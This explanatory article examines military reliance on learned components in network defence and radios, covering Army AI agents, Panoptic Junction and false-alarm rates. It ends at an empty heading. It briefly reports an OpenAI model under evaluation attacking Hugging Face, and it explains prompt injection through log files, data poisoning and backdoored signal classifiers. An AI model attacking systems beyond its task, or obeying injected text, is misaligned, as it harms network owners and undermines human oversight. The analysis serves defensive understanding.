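# Military AI in cyber defence and radio systems: the risks of depending on learned components

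## What are learned components, and what do they do in a military network?

A military network carries orders, positions and reports between headquarters, vehicles and individual soldiers. Part of it consists of computers and cables, which intruders attack much as they would a company's. The rest is radio, which an enemy can also overhear or jam. Armed forces are adding machine learning to the software that monitors computers for signs of intrusion and to radios that must find a usable frequency in a crowded or jammed band. They usually do this because attacks and interference can change faster than a person can respond. The risk is that a force comes to rely on software that fails in ways its operators do not expect and cannot correct in time. Most published measurements of these systems come from simulations and laboratories, and few from equipment in the field.

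### Written rules and learned behaviour

A conventional component follows rules that a person wrote. A malware signature, for example, is a pattern that identifies a piece of malicious software. An analyst studies the software, picks out the pattern and adds it to a list. Detection software compares files or network traffic with the list and raises an alert on a match. It misses attacks that nobody has catalogued.

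Radios have an equivalent. SINCGARS, the US Army's Single-Channel Ground and Airborne Radio System, can jump between frequencies many times a second, which makes it hard to follow or block. According to an Army lesson plan titled *SINCGARS*, the user first loads a "hopset", the list of frequencies the radio may hop between. The group's control station then sends an identifier and a synchronisation time, made up of the last two digits of the day count plus the hour and minute. Every radio in the group must hold the same time to hop correctly.

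A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data or experience. Its designers choose the data, the form of the model and the measure of success, and a training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers until it scores well. LIMSWiki's *Intrusion detection system* contrasts signature-based detection, which recognises bad patterns, with anomaly-based detection, which looks for departures from a model of good traffic, often built with machine learning. An anomaly detector can therefore flag an attack that no analyst has catalogued, but it can also flag harmless activity that is unusual, such as a logistics clerk working late.

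A technician can read a hopset line by line, but not a neural network. In use, it matters more that a machine-learning model returns a value for every input, including inputs absent from its training data, as Haigh (2026) points out in *Cognitive RF Systems*. People want such models for this reason, but it can also make failures harder to notice. A radio with no hopset does not hop, and its operator soon notices, whereas a signal classifier that meets an unfamiliar signal will usually still return a label.

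### Classifiers, reinforcement-learning agents and language-model agents

The simplest learned component is the classifier. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines classification as predicting which of a set of discrete categories an input belongs to. The categories may be "benign" and "malicious" in network defence, or types of signal in radio. A classifier only outputs a label, so a person or another system has to act on it.

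A cyber defence agent selects defensive actions on a network and carries them out, with or without human approval. Many research agents use reinforcement learning, in which a model acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to increase future rewards. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes CAGE Challenge 2, a public competition from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, set on a simulated network that supported a factory. The simulated attacker started with full control of one user's machine and tried to reach the server that kept operations running. At each time step the defending agent could take one action: survey the whole network, analyse one machine, plant one of eight decoys, remove the attacker from a machine, restore a machine to a clean state, or do nothing. Most of these thirteen basic actions need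 a target machine, so the agent had 145 possible choices.

The organisers wrote down what they wanted as a formula for the reward at each step:

R = −0.1(h − 1) − s − r − 10m

Here h is the number of ordinary machines that the attacker fully controls, s is the number of servers it controls, r is 1 if the defender has used the restore action, and m is 1 if the attacker has disrupted the operational server. The formula subtracts one from h because the defender can never evict the attacker from its starting machine. The best possible score is zero. If the attacker holds three ordinary machines and one server while the defender uses the restore action, the step scores −2.2. If the attacker also disrupted the operational server in that step, the score would be −12.2.

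People wrote the reward formula, and training then produced the agent's strategy. Kiely and colleagues found that different algorithms of the same general class arrived at different strategies. So an officer who has read and approved the formula still does not know which machine the agent will restore next or when.

The language-model agent is the newest of the three. A large language model learns from a great deal of text and produces text in reply. It becomes an agent when developers give it tools and a goal. In a security team, such an agent might read an alert, search the relevant logs, write a summary and disconnect a suspect computer. This flexibility brings a risk that the other two kinds do not share in this form, because the agent receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. An intruder who can write a sentence into a log file may be able to redirect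 the agent that reads it, an attack that Vassilev and colleagues class as prompt injection.

### What a radio receives

Learned components in radios work on pairs of numbers called IQ samples. An antenna picks up a changing voltage, and the receiver measures it at regular intervals. PySDR's *IQ Sampling*, a chapter of an online textbook on software-defined radio, sums up the process as "radio waves in, numbers out". Each sample consists of two numbers, I and Q, which give the strengths of two waves a quarter of a cycle apart. Together they determine the incoming wave's size, √(I² + Q²), and its phase, meaning how far through its cycle it is. For instance, an I of 0.7 and a Q of −0.4 describe a wave of size 0.806 at an angle of about −30 degrees. A receiver with a sample rate of 2 MHz produces two million IQ samples every second.

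Modulation is how a transmitter puts data onto the wave, for example by switching rapidly between agreed values of I and Q. Each switch carries one bit if there are two agreed values and ten bits if there are 1,024, but the 1,024 values lie so close together that a little noise is enough to make the receiver mistake one for another.

The amount of noise a link can tolerate depends on its signal-to-noise ratio, the power of the wanted signal divided by the power of the noise. Engineers state this ratio in decibels, where 10 decibels means ten times the power and 3 decibels means roughly double. Applied EE's *I/Q Signals & Quadrature* puts the requirement for the 1,024-value scheme at about 35 decibels, a signal roughly three thousand times stronger than the noise, and estimates that each additional bit needs around 3 decibels more.

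Jamming is deliberate interference in which the enemy transmits on the same frequency to overpower the signal. The victim can raise its power, switch to a slower and more robust modulation, or change frequency. Radios that use frequency hopping change frequency constantly. An Army training lesson, *Prepare/Operate SINCGARS Non-ICOM Frequency Hopping (Net Member)*, teaches that hopping can reduce interference to a level with little or no effect on communications, but the lesson covers an old radio and its claim is no guarantee against a modern jammer.

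### The path of one message

Suppose a staff officer at a division headquarters sends a change of orders to a platoon leader in the field.

The message begins on an office computer. Security software on that machine records running programs, logins and changes to files, while sensors at the edge of the headquarters network examine passing traffic. Both send alerts to a central console, often far more than the people on watch can read. A learned component may first be used here to sort the alerts, either a classifier that ranks them or a language-model agent that groups and summarises them.

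NIST's *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007) separates detection systems, which find possible incidents, from prevention systems, which can also try to stop them, and notes that administrators can usually switch prevention on or off for each type of alert. A learned agent may take over part of that choice and respond automatically. Its mistakes can then do more than waste an analyst's time, as a wrong label does, because a wrong response may cut the officer's computer off the network and prevent the order from being sent.

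After leaving the building, the message crosses two layers of the network, which the U.S. Army's *Techniques for Tactical Radio Operations* (2020) calls the upper and lower tiers. The upper tier uses satellite and other high-capacity links to join command posts at corps, division and brigade. The lower tier serves units from brigade down to team leaders, mostly through software-defined radios, whose signalling method is a program that the manual calls a waveform. Before an operation, the battalion's signal staff plan the network, set the parameters and load the waveforms onto the radios. According to the manual, they still do many of these tasks by hand.

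On the last hop, from a vehicle to the platoon leader's handset, learned components may do three more jobs. The first is spectrum sensing, which detects which frequencies are in use. The second is signal identification, which determines what is using them. This includes modulation classification, which works out from a received signal how the sender encoded its data, and radio fingerprinting, which recognises an individual transmitter by small imperfections in its hardware. The third is choosing a channel or waveform based on this information. A radio that senses the spectrum and changes its own frequency, power or waveform in response is called a cognitive radio.

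Few radios do all of that on their own. Haigh, a consultant who has long worked on such systems, describes a range that runs from lookup tables, through systems that take account of the mission, to ones that adapt and keep learning after deployment. She argues that traditional designs are failing because engagements move too fast, a single transceiver may have more than a thousand adjustable settings, and no fixed method can cope with a previously unseen transmitter. This is a practitioner's judgement, and her slides include no field data. She also points out that radios that choose their own frequencies, instead of following a preset hopset, have to negotiate the choice with each other, possibly over the link that the enemy is jamming.

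### How engineers describe errors and attacks

InformIT's *Intrusion Detection Overview* defines a false positive as an alarm on legitimate activity and a false negative as an attack that the system misses. The detection rate is the share of real attacks that raise an alert, so a system that catches nine attacks out of ten has a rate of 90 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate events that raise an alert, so a system that flags one legitimate login in a thousand has a rate of 0.1 per cent.

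Even a false-alarm rate that low can produce mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. If a network produces a million legitimate events a day and ten hostile ones, the system just described would raise nine true alerts and a thousand false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be real. Engineers can make the system less sensitive to reduce false alarms, but it then usually misses more attacks.

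Both rates hold only for the data used to measure them. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it processes in use, and it can occur without enemy action. For example, an intrusion detector trained on office traffic at a home garrison may perform badly when the same unit deploys and sends all its traffic over a slow satellite link.

The remaining terms describe deliberate interference with a model:

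- An adversarial example is an input that an attacker alters on purpose so that the model misjudges it. Vassilev and colleagues cite stop signs that image classifiers took for speed-limit signs; a transmitter could likewise add a small calculated disturbance to its signal so that an enemy classifier mislabels it.
- Poisoning corrupts what a model learns from. An intruder who is already inside a network might generate a trickle of odd traffic for weeks while an anomaly detector is learning what normal looks like.
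- A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A signal classifier might pass every acceptance test and still label as friendly any transmission that contains one particular short pattern. The trigger has to be rare in ordinary operation, or users would notice.

Adversarial examples, poisoning and backdoors require different kinds of access. To use an adversarial example, an attacker may only need to send the model an input, which anyone with a radio transmitter within range can do. To poison a model, an attacker must influence its training data or training process. An attacker can plant a backdoor the same way or by tampering with the finished model.

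### Four questions that define dependence

A force depends on a component when losing it would remove more capability than the force can replace in the time it has. This is true of any component, learned or not. The U.S. Army manual lists five functional components of the lower tier, including the radios, the waveforms and the network management system, and warns that the whole tier is in jeopardy if any one of them fails to start and run. Four questions help show how far a force depends on a given component, and the alert sorter at the division headquarters can serve as an example.

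Suppose the alert sorter reduces ten thousand alerts a shift to two hundred, and the four analysts on watch can read fifty each. If the sorter stops, they can still read two hundred alerts, but these will be a more or less arbitrary 2 per cent of the queue.

If an older set of written priority rules is still on the server, a supervisor may have it running as a fallback in minutes. If the unit deleted those rules when it adopted the sorter, somebody has to write them again during an attack.

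A watch team that has only ever worked from alerts sorted by a learned component may not know where to begin without it, whereas analysts who learned the job on raw alerts can go back to them, though slowly.

A military force has some choice over who supplies a model if it holds the model, understands it and can retrain it. If the model runs on a contractor's servers, or only the contractor can update it, it is available only as long as the contractor is willing and reachable.

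How often a unit uses a learned component does not show how much the unit depends on it. A headquarters might have a language model draft its incident summaries every day, but losing the model would only mean an extra hour of typing. A radio might need its learned channel selector on only a few days of heavy jamming a year, when no operator could retune by hand fast enough to keep the link working. Ranking the two by hours of use would wrongly put the language model first. Dependence can also change while the software stays the same. A six-hour delay that would barely matter in garrison could decide an engagement, and a unit that could safely lose its alert sorter last year may not be able to this year if the two people who could work without it have left.

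## How much do armed forces rely on them today?

Armed forces already use learned components every day to defend computer networks, but in the best-documented cases people still check the software's work. Most of the public evidence comes from the US Army, and much of it from officials speaking at conferences, who have reason to present their programmes favourably. There is less evidence on radios, and it mostly concerns research.

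Announcements often leave unclear whether a system is fielded, piloted, researched or only advertised. Units use a fielded system in their ordinary work. A pilot is a limited trial with real users or on a real network. A researched system exists only in a laboratory or a simulation, and an advertised system is supported only by its seller's claims. The agent platform of Wraithwatch, an American company, is an advertised system. *Cyberdefense company to leverage AI tools for U.S. federal agencies* (Daigle, 2026) relays the company's report of a $30 million contract to deploy the platform at several agencies. If the report is right, there is demand for the platform, but the report is not evidence that the platform works or that any agency relies on it.

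### AI agents at US Army Cyber Command

Army Cyber Command, which operates and defends the Army's networks, uses a platform called Gabriel Nimbus to collect data from across them. In June 2026 the command described two additions to the platform: NimbusAI, which runs analysis workflows, and GuardianGPT, which lets an operator query the data in ordinary English. *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026) presents both as part of the platform that soldiers already use, so by the Army's own account they are fielded. But the article is promotional and gives no error rates.

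The command's more ambitious effort is Task Force Lexington, a team of about ten soldiers and civilians that it set up in April 2026 to build AI agents. Each agent has the same work role as a human member of the force, such as data engineer or host analyst, who examines individual computers for signs of intrusion. *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026), from AFCEA, a US association for military communications, reports that each agent has a job qualification record, as a soldier would, and goes through training before it carries out a mission while a human watches. When it makes a mistake, staff show it the right method and it trains again.

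By August the agents were in use on the Defense Department's network. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* reports 17 agentic "mission elements and cyber protection mission elements" that search the network every day. AFCEA's account of the same speech applies 17 only to the mission elements and lists the cyber protection elements separately. Neither account defines an element, so the figure does not show how many agents there are or how much of the network they cover.

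In October Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said that Task Force Lexington had "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, but this plan is some way from a working team. According to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), the agents train and operate in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, before the command lets them onto the Army's part of the network. The task force is therefore best described as a growing pilot on a live network.

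It is not entirely clear how closely people supervise the agents. Eubank said in October that all work had a human in the loop, which usually means that a person must approve each action beforehand. AFCEA quotes him in August as saying that humans were "in and on the loop", and a person on the loop only watches and steps in when necessary. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) adds that each machine team checks in with its human team daily. This check may be in addition to approval for each risky action. If it is the main check, an agent could do a great deal between checks when it works much faster than a person.

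The command intends to loosen its control over its agents. Ceder (2026) reports in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* that a governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. Eubank has described reducing the guardrails step by step as agents improve, and he said in October that none of the agents had strayed. That is encouraging, but it covers about six months of closely watched work, so it is weak evidence of how agents would behave with fewer checks.

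Officials say the agents save a great deal of time. Eubank claimed that one could do six months of an analytics support officer's work in two days. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports a more modest claim from Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, that an agent built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. Neither figure comes from an independent test, and neither includes the errors that people later had to find and correct.

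Other officials are more cautious. In Mitchell (2026), *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*, Paul Damchik, a senior adviser in Army intelligence, praises automated target recognition but says that automated analysis in the intelligence community "doesn't exist today". The Air Force's deputy chief information officer, Keith Hardiman, told the same audience that AI augments people and does not replace them. Both were discussing more than network defence, but their remarks are a reason to be cautious about the claim of six months' work in two days.

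### Panoptic Junction

Panoptic Junction is a monitoring tool with a longer public history. It began in 2023, when Lieutenant General Maria Barrett, then head of Army Cyber Command, asked her staff to automate tasks that were hard to get right at scale. DefenseScoop's *DOD using Army tool to fulfill directive under AI executive order* reports that they chose continuous monitoring, largely to catch "living off the land", in which an intruder uses legitimate tools already on a system, such as its remote-administration software, so there may be no malicious file for a signature to match. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that US officials have found inside American critical infrastructure, uses this technique, and the Army modelled one of the tool's two main test scenarios on the group's behaviour.

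The tool first compares the Defense Department's authorisation records for a computer system, which describe how the system is built, with intelligence on current threats, and lists the most important risks to that part of the network. A second set of AI functions then uses the list to guide a search of the event logs for anomalies. If, for example, the records showed that administrators managed a supply server with remote-access software, and intelligence showed intruders abusing that software, the tool could prioritise that server's logins.

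Booz Allen Hamilton, a defence contractor, built the prototype from off-the-shelf AI systems, which Barrett said kept the price low. Officials gave its success rate at detecting malicious activity as 87 or roughly 90 per cent, which does not account for false alarms. DefenseScoop's *Army Cyber AI monitoring tool moves to 12-month pilot* describes a year-long pilot with US Cyber Command that aimed, among other things, to reduce false alarms.

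The tool's present status is uncertain, so it is safest to call it an advanced pilot. *Forging the Future* (Roman, 2025), an Army article from July 2025, describes a 12-month production pilot as under way. If it ran to schedule, it would have ended by the summer of 2026. In August 2026, Brandon Pugh, principal cyber adviser to the Secretary of the Army, described the tool as already identifying threats well, but he did not say how many networks it monitored or whether it had become a permanent programme.

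Roman also describes the command's long-term plan to move from AI that assists people to semi-autonomous agents by 2033. Within about a year of that article, the command had agents searching its networks daily under supervision, and the Army was seeking agents that could respond to attacks on their own.

### Project Griffin and the move from detection to response

Project Griffin is the Army's attempt to let software act against intruders as well as detect them. It grew out of an exercise at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026. EIN Presswire's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, a reprint of an Army release, describes a fictional crisis in the Indo-Pacific in which an adversary used AI to launch continuous, adapting attacks faster than human defenders could respond. Executives from 14 companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services,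 discussed which existing products could help.

Pugh's office drew up about 20 possible capabilities, then narrowed them to three areas, according to AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*. One is automated response, which Griffin covers. The other two are agents that deceive attackers, for instance by luring them away from valuable systems, and agents that test the Army's own security.

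Under Griffin, the Army wants a system called the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node, or IRON. It would take in data from the Army's network sensors, separate real threats from false alarms and send commands to security products already on the network, such as Microsoft Defender. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026) reports that administrators must also be able to halt or reverse its actions. Wayne Sok, the Army's product manager for defensive cyber warfare, also worried that "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed".

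The Army published its request in late August 2026 and left it open for about a week. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*, which draws on the magazine *National Defense*, reports that the Army received 108 submissions and picked ten finalists, then two winners. Pugh expected to announce the winners on 16 October. Later that month, the Army named Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, a technology integrator. *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026) puts the combined value of the two awards at $2.6 million. World Wide Technology is working with the company Crogl to connect agents to the tools and data that cyber teams already use.

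Griffin is therefore a pilot that has only just begun, and nobody depends on IRON yet. The Army has also not decided which actions the agents may take. Eubank asked, "are we as humans ready to let the agent actually take action?"

US Cyber Command requested $5 million for AI in fiscal 2026, about 0.4 per cent of the Pentagon's $1.3 billion cyber research budget, according to Enterprise Security Tech. But spending is a poor guide to dependence on AI. As Barrett's remark about Panoptic Junction shows, a force can buy an important capability cheaply when the expensive part, the AI model, already exists.

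### Top-secret networks and other countries

US Cyber Command, which directs cyber operations for all the services, has the same head as the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals-intelligence agency. In 2026 the two set up a joint task force to assess how commercial AI models could run safely on their most highly classified networks. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* bases its account of the task force on a Politico report that cites three unnamed people. If they are right, the use of these models is still being assessed and no pilot has begun. They said the two organisations acted because new models find security flaws faster than the best human hackers.

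Eubank said that Army Cyber Command, by contrast, had "purposely" avoided commercial frontier models, the most capable ones that large AI companies sell, because of their running costs and a lack of rules for governing AI. Army Cyber Command could end up depending on a small team of its own, and the other organisation on a few large suppliers.

In Europe, the publicly known work is mainly research. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory has funded the Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme, which produced a simulator for training defensive agents. A NATO research group has published a design for an agent that would run on a military vehicle or other platform and defend it without outside help. Neither is a system in service.

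China and Russia disclose much less about how they defend their own networks. American officials often say that adversaries use AI in attacks, but this does not show how far Chinese or Russian forces rely on learned defences. A country could attack with AI agents while its own defenders still worked mostly by hand.

### Radios and electronic warfare

Much military radio equipment still follows settings that people load in advance, as SINCGARS does with its hopset. Practitioners use the word "cognitive" so broadly that a buyer cannot tell from the label whether a radio contains a learned component. To know that, the buyer needs the supplier to explain how the radio makes its choices.

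The best-known American work on learned radios is research. In the Spectrum Collaboration Challenge, which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ended in 2019, teams built radios that used AI to share crowded frequencies with radios of other designs. The teams competed in a large emulator, a set of computers that imitates how signals travel between real radios. The contest provided evidence that the approach could work in the emulator, but it did not supply the radios to troops.

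Some signal-recognition software is on the market, such as a product from the American company DeepSig that uses neural networks to detect and classify signals. But one cannot tell from a sale whether a unit uses the software to make decisions or keeps it alongside an older method for comparison.

Electronic warfare is the use of radio energy to detect, jam or deceive an enemy's radars and communications. In the early 2010s, DARPA began programmes on jammers that could work out a response to an unfamiliar radar or radio during a mission. The Army's ambitions are more recent. In August 2025, FedTech's *TechNet Augusta* (2025) listed autonomous electronic warfare among the long-term uses Barrett saw for AI, which suggests that her command did not yet consider it ready. Militaries keep the details of their jammers secret, so they may well have fielded learned systems without any public record.

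### The case for adoption

The strongest argument for learned components is that people already cannot keep up without them. The captain who leads the integration of Gabriel Nimbus says it collects data so well that soldiers could not make sense of it fast enough to act. More trained analysts would help, but they are scarce, and Eubank calls agents the fastest and easiest way to augment his workforce.

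The speed of attacks makes the shortage worse. TechRadar's *US Army’s AI agents are learning real cyber jobs* reports that Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, the Army's deputy chief of staff for communications and networks, said the Army defends its network at human speed while adversaries work at machine speed. If an enemy launched a thousand automated attacks at once, and an analyst needed ten minutes to examine and stop each one, four analysts would need almost 42 hours to deal with them all. Even if nine in ten of the attacks were harmless, the analysts would have to examine them to find that out.

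In July 2026, an OpenAI model under evaluation attacked the machine-learning company Hugging Face. Sok called the incident a "reality check" because nobody had intended it, and he argued that a deliberate attack could be worse. The incident supports the claim that software can already carry out an intrusion without a person directing each step, though it can also be read as a warning against putting agents on military networks.

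Signatures also miss some attacks, such as living off the land, no matter how many people a force employs. Roman gives the Army's own example of what learned tools can add. She reports that AI found hidden enemy control channels in the traffic that computers use to look up internet addresses, and that the analysis took minutes instead of the days traditional methods would have taken.

A vehicle or forward headquarters may also lose contact with the analysts who protect it. The NATO design starts from this problem, because a defence that needs a distant expert's approval cannot work while the link is down.

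In radio systems, the same argument concerns threat libraries. An aircraft's warning equipment compares the signals it receives with a library of known emitters, such as the radars of enemy missile batteries. Specialists update the library after somebody has recorded and analysed a new signal. An enemy with a software-defined radar can change its signal by loading a new program, perhaps several times before the next update arrives. Equipment that could recognise the new signal's purpose and choose a response in flight might save the aircraft on the first encounter.

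These arguments make a good case that purely manual defence cannot keep up, but they are much weaker evidence that a given agent or classifier will do better, because a fast but wrong response may cause more damage than a slow, correct one. Pugh argues that the Army cannot "shy away from fully embracing the technology because of potential fears". One can accept his point about the threat and still want to know what happens when each component stops working.

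### What the Army would lose without its agents or its monitor

Task Force Lexington and Panoptic Junction are documented well enough to apply the four questions about dependence to them: how much capability is lost without the learned component, how soon a fallback can start running, whether people can work without the component, and who controls its supply.

If Task Force Lexington's agents stopped tomorrow, the Army would lose some daily searching of its networks but probably no entire function, because the agents copy human roles and people are still responsible for risk. But the better the agents perform, the sooner the Army could come to depend on them. Eubank claims they do six months' work in two days, which is about ninety times faster. If that is right and commanders begin to plan on getting the work in two days, no realistic number of spare officers could take over when an agent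 failed.

If the agents fail, people must do the work themselves, and how well they can do it depends on their training. At present they know the jobs well enough to correct the agents, but the workforce may become less skilled if new analysts mostly review finished work. NimbusAI could have the same effect, since it is meant to spare soldiers from digging through data to find a threat.

The Army has a fairly secure supply of agents in Task Force Lexington, because its own staff build and train them. But about ten people do this for the whole command, and several could leave or change posts in the same year. Neither DefenseScoop nor AFCEA names the models the agents run on, so it is hard to judge whether the Army could maintain them without outside help.

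If Panoptic Junction failed, analysts could return to the event logs and older monitoring tools, perhaps within hours. They would then be weakest against living off the land, the technique the Army built the tool to catch. The severity would depend on how many networks the tool watches and whether local staff still search their logs independently. Officials have not said publicly how many networks it watches or whether staff still do those searches. They also have not said whether the Army can retrain the tool without Booz Allen Hamilton, or what would happen if the maker of one of its off-the-shelf models withdrew that model.

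For now, Panoptic Junction sends its alerts to people, who can ignore them. Pugh wants to let the tool "take action". If it did, a failure could leave attacks unanswered as well as unseen, even if nobody had changed the model that detects them. It is not publicly known whether the Army has ever run an exercise with the tool or the agents switched off to see how its analysts cope.

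## Why do learned cyber defences fail when nobody attacks the model?

Real attacks are so rare among ordinary events that even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. Networks and malicious software change after a model is trained, and the data researchers use to train and test models often differ from real traffic. Agents that act on a network share these weaknesses, and their mistakes can take working computers out of service.

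### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose a military network produces 10 million events a day, of which 100 are malicious. A detector catches 90 per cent of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the legitimate ones. It raises 90 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones. If an analyst needs two minutes to check each alert, checking one day's alerts takes about 336 hours, or the eight-hour shifts of about 42 analysts.

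The share of alerts that are real follows from Bayes' theorem:

share = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the proportion of events that are malicious, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. In this example p is only 0.00001, so f matters far more than d. Even a perfect detection rate would raise the share only from 0.89 to 0.99 per cent. Changing the false-positive rate, with detection still at 90 per cent, makes much more difference:

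| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.001% | about 100 | 47% |

The argument goes back to Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. In his medical example, a test is right 99 per cent of the time and the disease affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

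Axelsson then imagined a small site that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. With perfect detection and one false alarm per 100,000 records, about two-thirds of the alarms would be real. With 70 per cent detection, the share would still be 58 per cent. But at one false alarm per 1,000 records, it would fall to about 2 per cent, even with perfect detection. He doubted that detectors could keep false alarms down to one per 100,000 records and still catch at least half of all intrusions. He also expected a security officer who saw mostly false alarms to start ignoring all of them, even if there was time to investigate each one. He acknowledged that his attack frequencies were assumptions, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change the conclusion.

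Because malicious events are so rare, the absence of an alert is also less reassuring than it looks. In the first example, nearly 10 million events raise no alert and only ten of them are malicious, so the absence of an alert is correct 99.9999 per cent of the time. The system has still missed ten malicious events, and an intruder may need only one.

A false-positive rate also means little unless the supplier explains what counts as an event. Suppose the 10 million events come from 10,000 computers, at 1,000 each. If every legitimate event has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of causing a false alarm, about 63 per cent of healthy computers will have at least one false alarm during the day. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent per computer per day therefore raises far fewer false alarms than one with a rate of 0.1 per cent per event.

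Grouping events can help the defender, because an intrusion usually leaves several traces. A detector that catches each of ten traces only half the time will catch at least one of them 99.9 per cent of the time if its misses are independent. Often they are not; for example, an intruder who uses an administrator's tools may look normal in all ten traces.

### The success rate of Panoptic Junction

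Panoptic Junction, the Army's AI monitoring tool, shows why a detection rate is not enough. In July 2025 Roman attributed the 87 per cent success rate to the tool's prototype phase. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, gave the figure of roughly 90 per cent in October 2026, according to The Vanguard USA, which cites the magazine *National Defense*. Pugh may have been rounding up the prototype result or describing a newer one.

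Both figures most likely refer to the detection rate. On the example network, a tool with a 90 per cent detection rate could raise either 100 or 100,000 false alerts a day. If "success" instead meant the share of all events labelled correctly, 90 per cent would be a very poor result, since a tool that never raised an alert would score 99.999 per cent.

The number of misses also depends on somebody's judgement. In a 2024 interview with DefenseScoop, Lieutenant General Maria Barrett, then head of Army Cyber Command, said that missed detections "were either unsuccessful attacks or behaviors that could be categorized as benign". Defenders would usually want to know about unsuccessful attacks too. The benign category is a particular concern for a tool meant to catch living off the land, because that technique works by looking like ordinary administration. The benign label is easy to check if the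 evaluators knew beforehand which events were hostile, but if they sorted the misses afterwards, the success rate partly reflects their judgement.

False alarms would matter more if the tool could act on its findings, as Pugh hopes it will. In the example, a tool that disconnected a computer at every alert would cause about 10,000 wrongful disconnections a day. Its designers would presumably restrict it to acting on its highest-confidence alerts, but they would still need to know the false-positive rate for those alerts.

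The same problem could affect NimbusAI, which is meant to show soldiers "an already-identified threat", as its integration lead told Garrett. If most of what it flags is harmless, soldiers will spend much of their time clearing false alarms. Erbacher and colleagues (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argue that researchers should analyse false positives as deeply as true ones because there are so many of them. For an Army tool, this would mean publishing what the false alarms were and how much of soldiers' time they took, alongside the success rate.

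### Changes in traffic and malware

Sommer and Paxson, in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), asked why machine learning was so much harder to use for intrusion detection than for other tasks. Their reasons include the serious consequences of errors, the diversity of network traffic and a "semantic gap" between an anomaly and an attack. An online shop loses little by recommending the wrong book, but a missed intrusion may leave a military unit without its network. The semantic gap appears when a model flags a computer for sending ten times its usual amount of data overnight. The cause could be theft or a backup, and the model's output doesn't show which.

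Diverse traffic also makes it hard to define normal behaviour from any one period. A headquarters may install new software, connect an ally's computers or start using AI agents that query thousands of log entries an hour. An anomaly detector trained the month before may flag this legitimate activity. Malware authors also rewrite their code and adopt new techniques, so a classifier trained on last year's samples may not recognise this year's.

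Specialists call such gradual changes drift, and some of its effects are easier to notice than others. If the false-positive rate in the example rose from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent, analysts would face 30,000 false alerts a day instead of 10,000 and would soon complain. They would probably not notice if the detection rate fell from 90 to 60 per cent. They would receive 60 true alerts instead of 90, mixed in with 10,000 false ones, and defenders learn of a missed attack only if they discover it some other way.

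Written rules also go out of date. Axelsson warned that detectors with fixed rules cannot adapt to new traffic, and that widening a rule to catch more variations increases the risk of false alarms. But an analyst can usually read an outdated rule and correct it the same day. Correcting a classifier requires recent examples with reliable labels, which take time to collect. An anomaly detector can learn from unlabelled traffic, but if an undiscovered intruder is already active, the detector may learn the intruder's behaviour as normal, even if the intruder never tries to poison the model.

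### Flaws in the test data

Researchers rarely have labelled traffic from a real military network, so they mostly rely on public datasets made by staging attacks on a test network and recording the results. Such data has long had problems. Axelsson noted that a 1998 evaluation seemed to show that low false-alarm rates were possible, but that the developers had received training data very similar to the test data. The evaluation therefore did not properly test how well their systems avoided false alarms on unfamiliar traffic.

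*Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000) is a long critique of the datasets from that period, which came from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. It concentrates on traffic recorded at the boundary of the monitored network and does not examine the records from individual computers in detail. It also notes that peer review rarely raises the searching questions that an in-depth examination of a project can. A flawed dataset can therefore pass into many later papers, whose reviewers look at the new detector and take the data for granted.

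Flaws in the data or the test can inflate a model's score. If every staged attack came from the same machine, a model could score well by learning that machine's address. If researchers shuffle the records before dividing them into training and test sets, pieces of one attack may end up in both, and the model only has to recognise attacks from its training data. Wrong labels can also train a model to miss a real attack, and the miss then counts as correct in the test.

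Even when every label is correct, a dataset can make a detector look more reliable than it is if attacks are more common in the data than on the real network. Suppose half the events in a dataset are attacks, which is convenient for training. If a detector catches 90 per cent of attacks and has a 0.1 per cent false-positive rate, 99.9 per cent of its alerts on that dataset would be correct. With the same error rates on a network with 100 attacks in 10 million events, only 0.9 per cent of its alerts would be correct.

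### CybORG and the CAGE challenges

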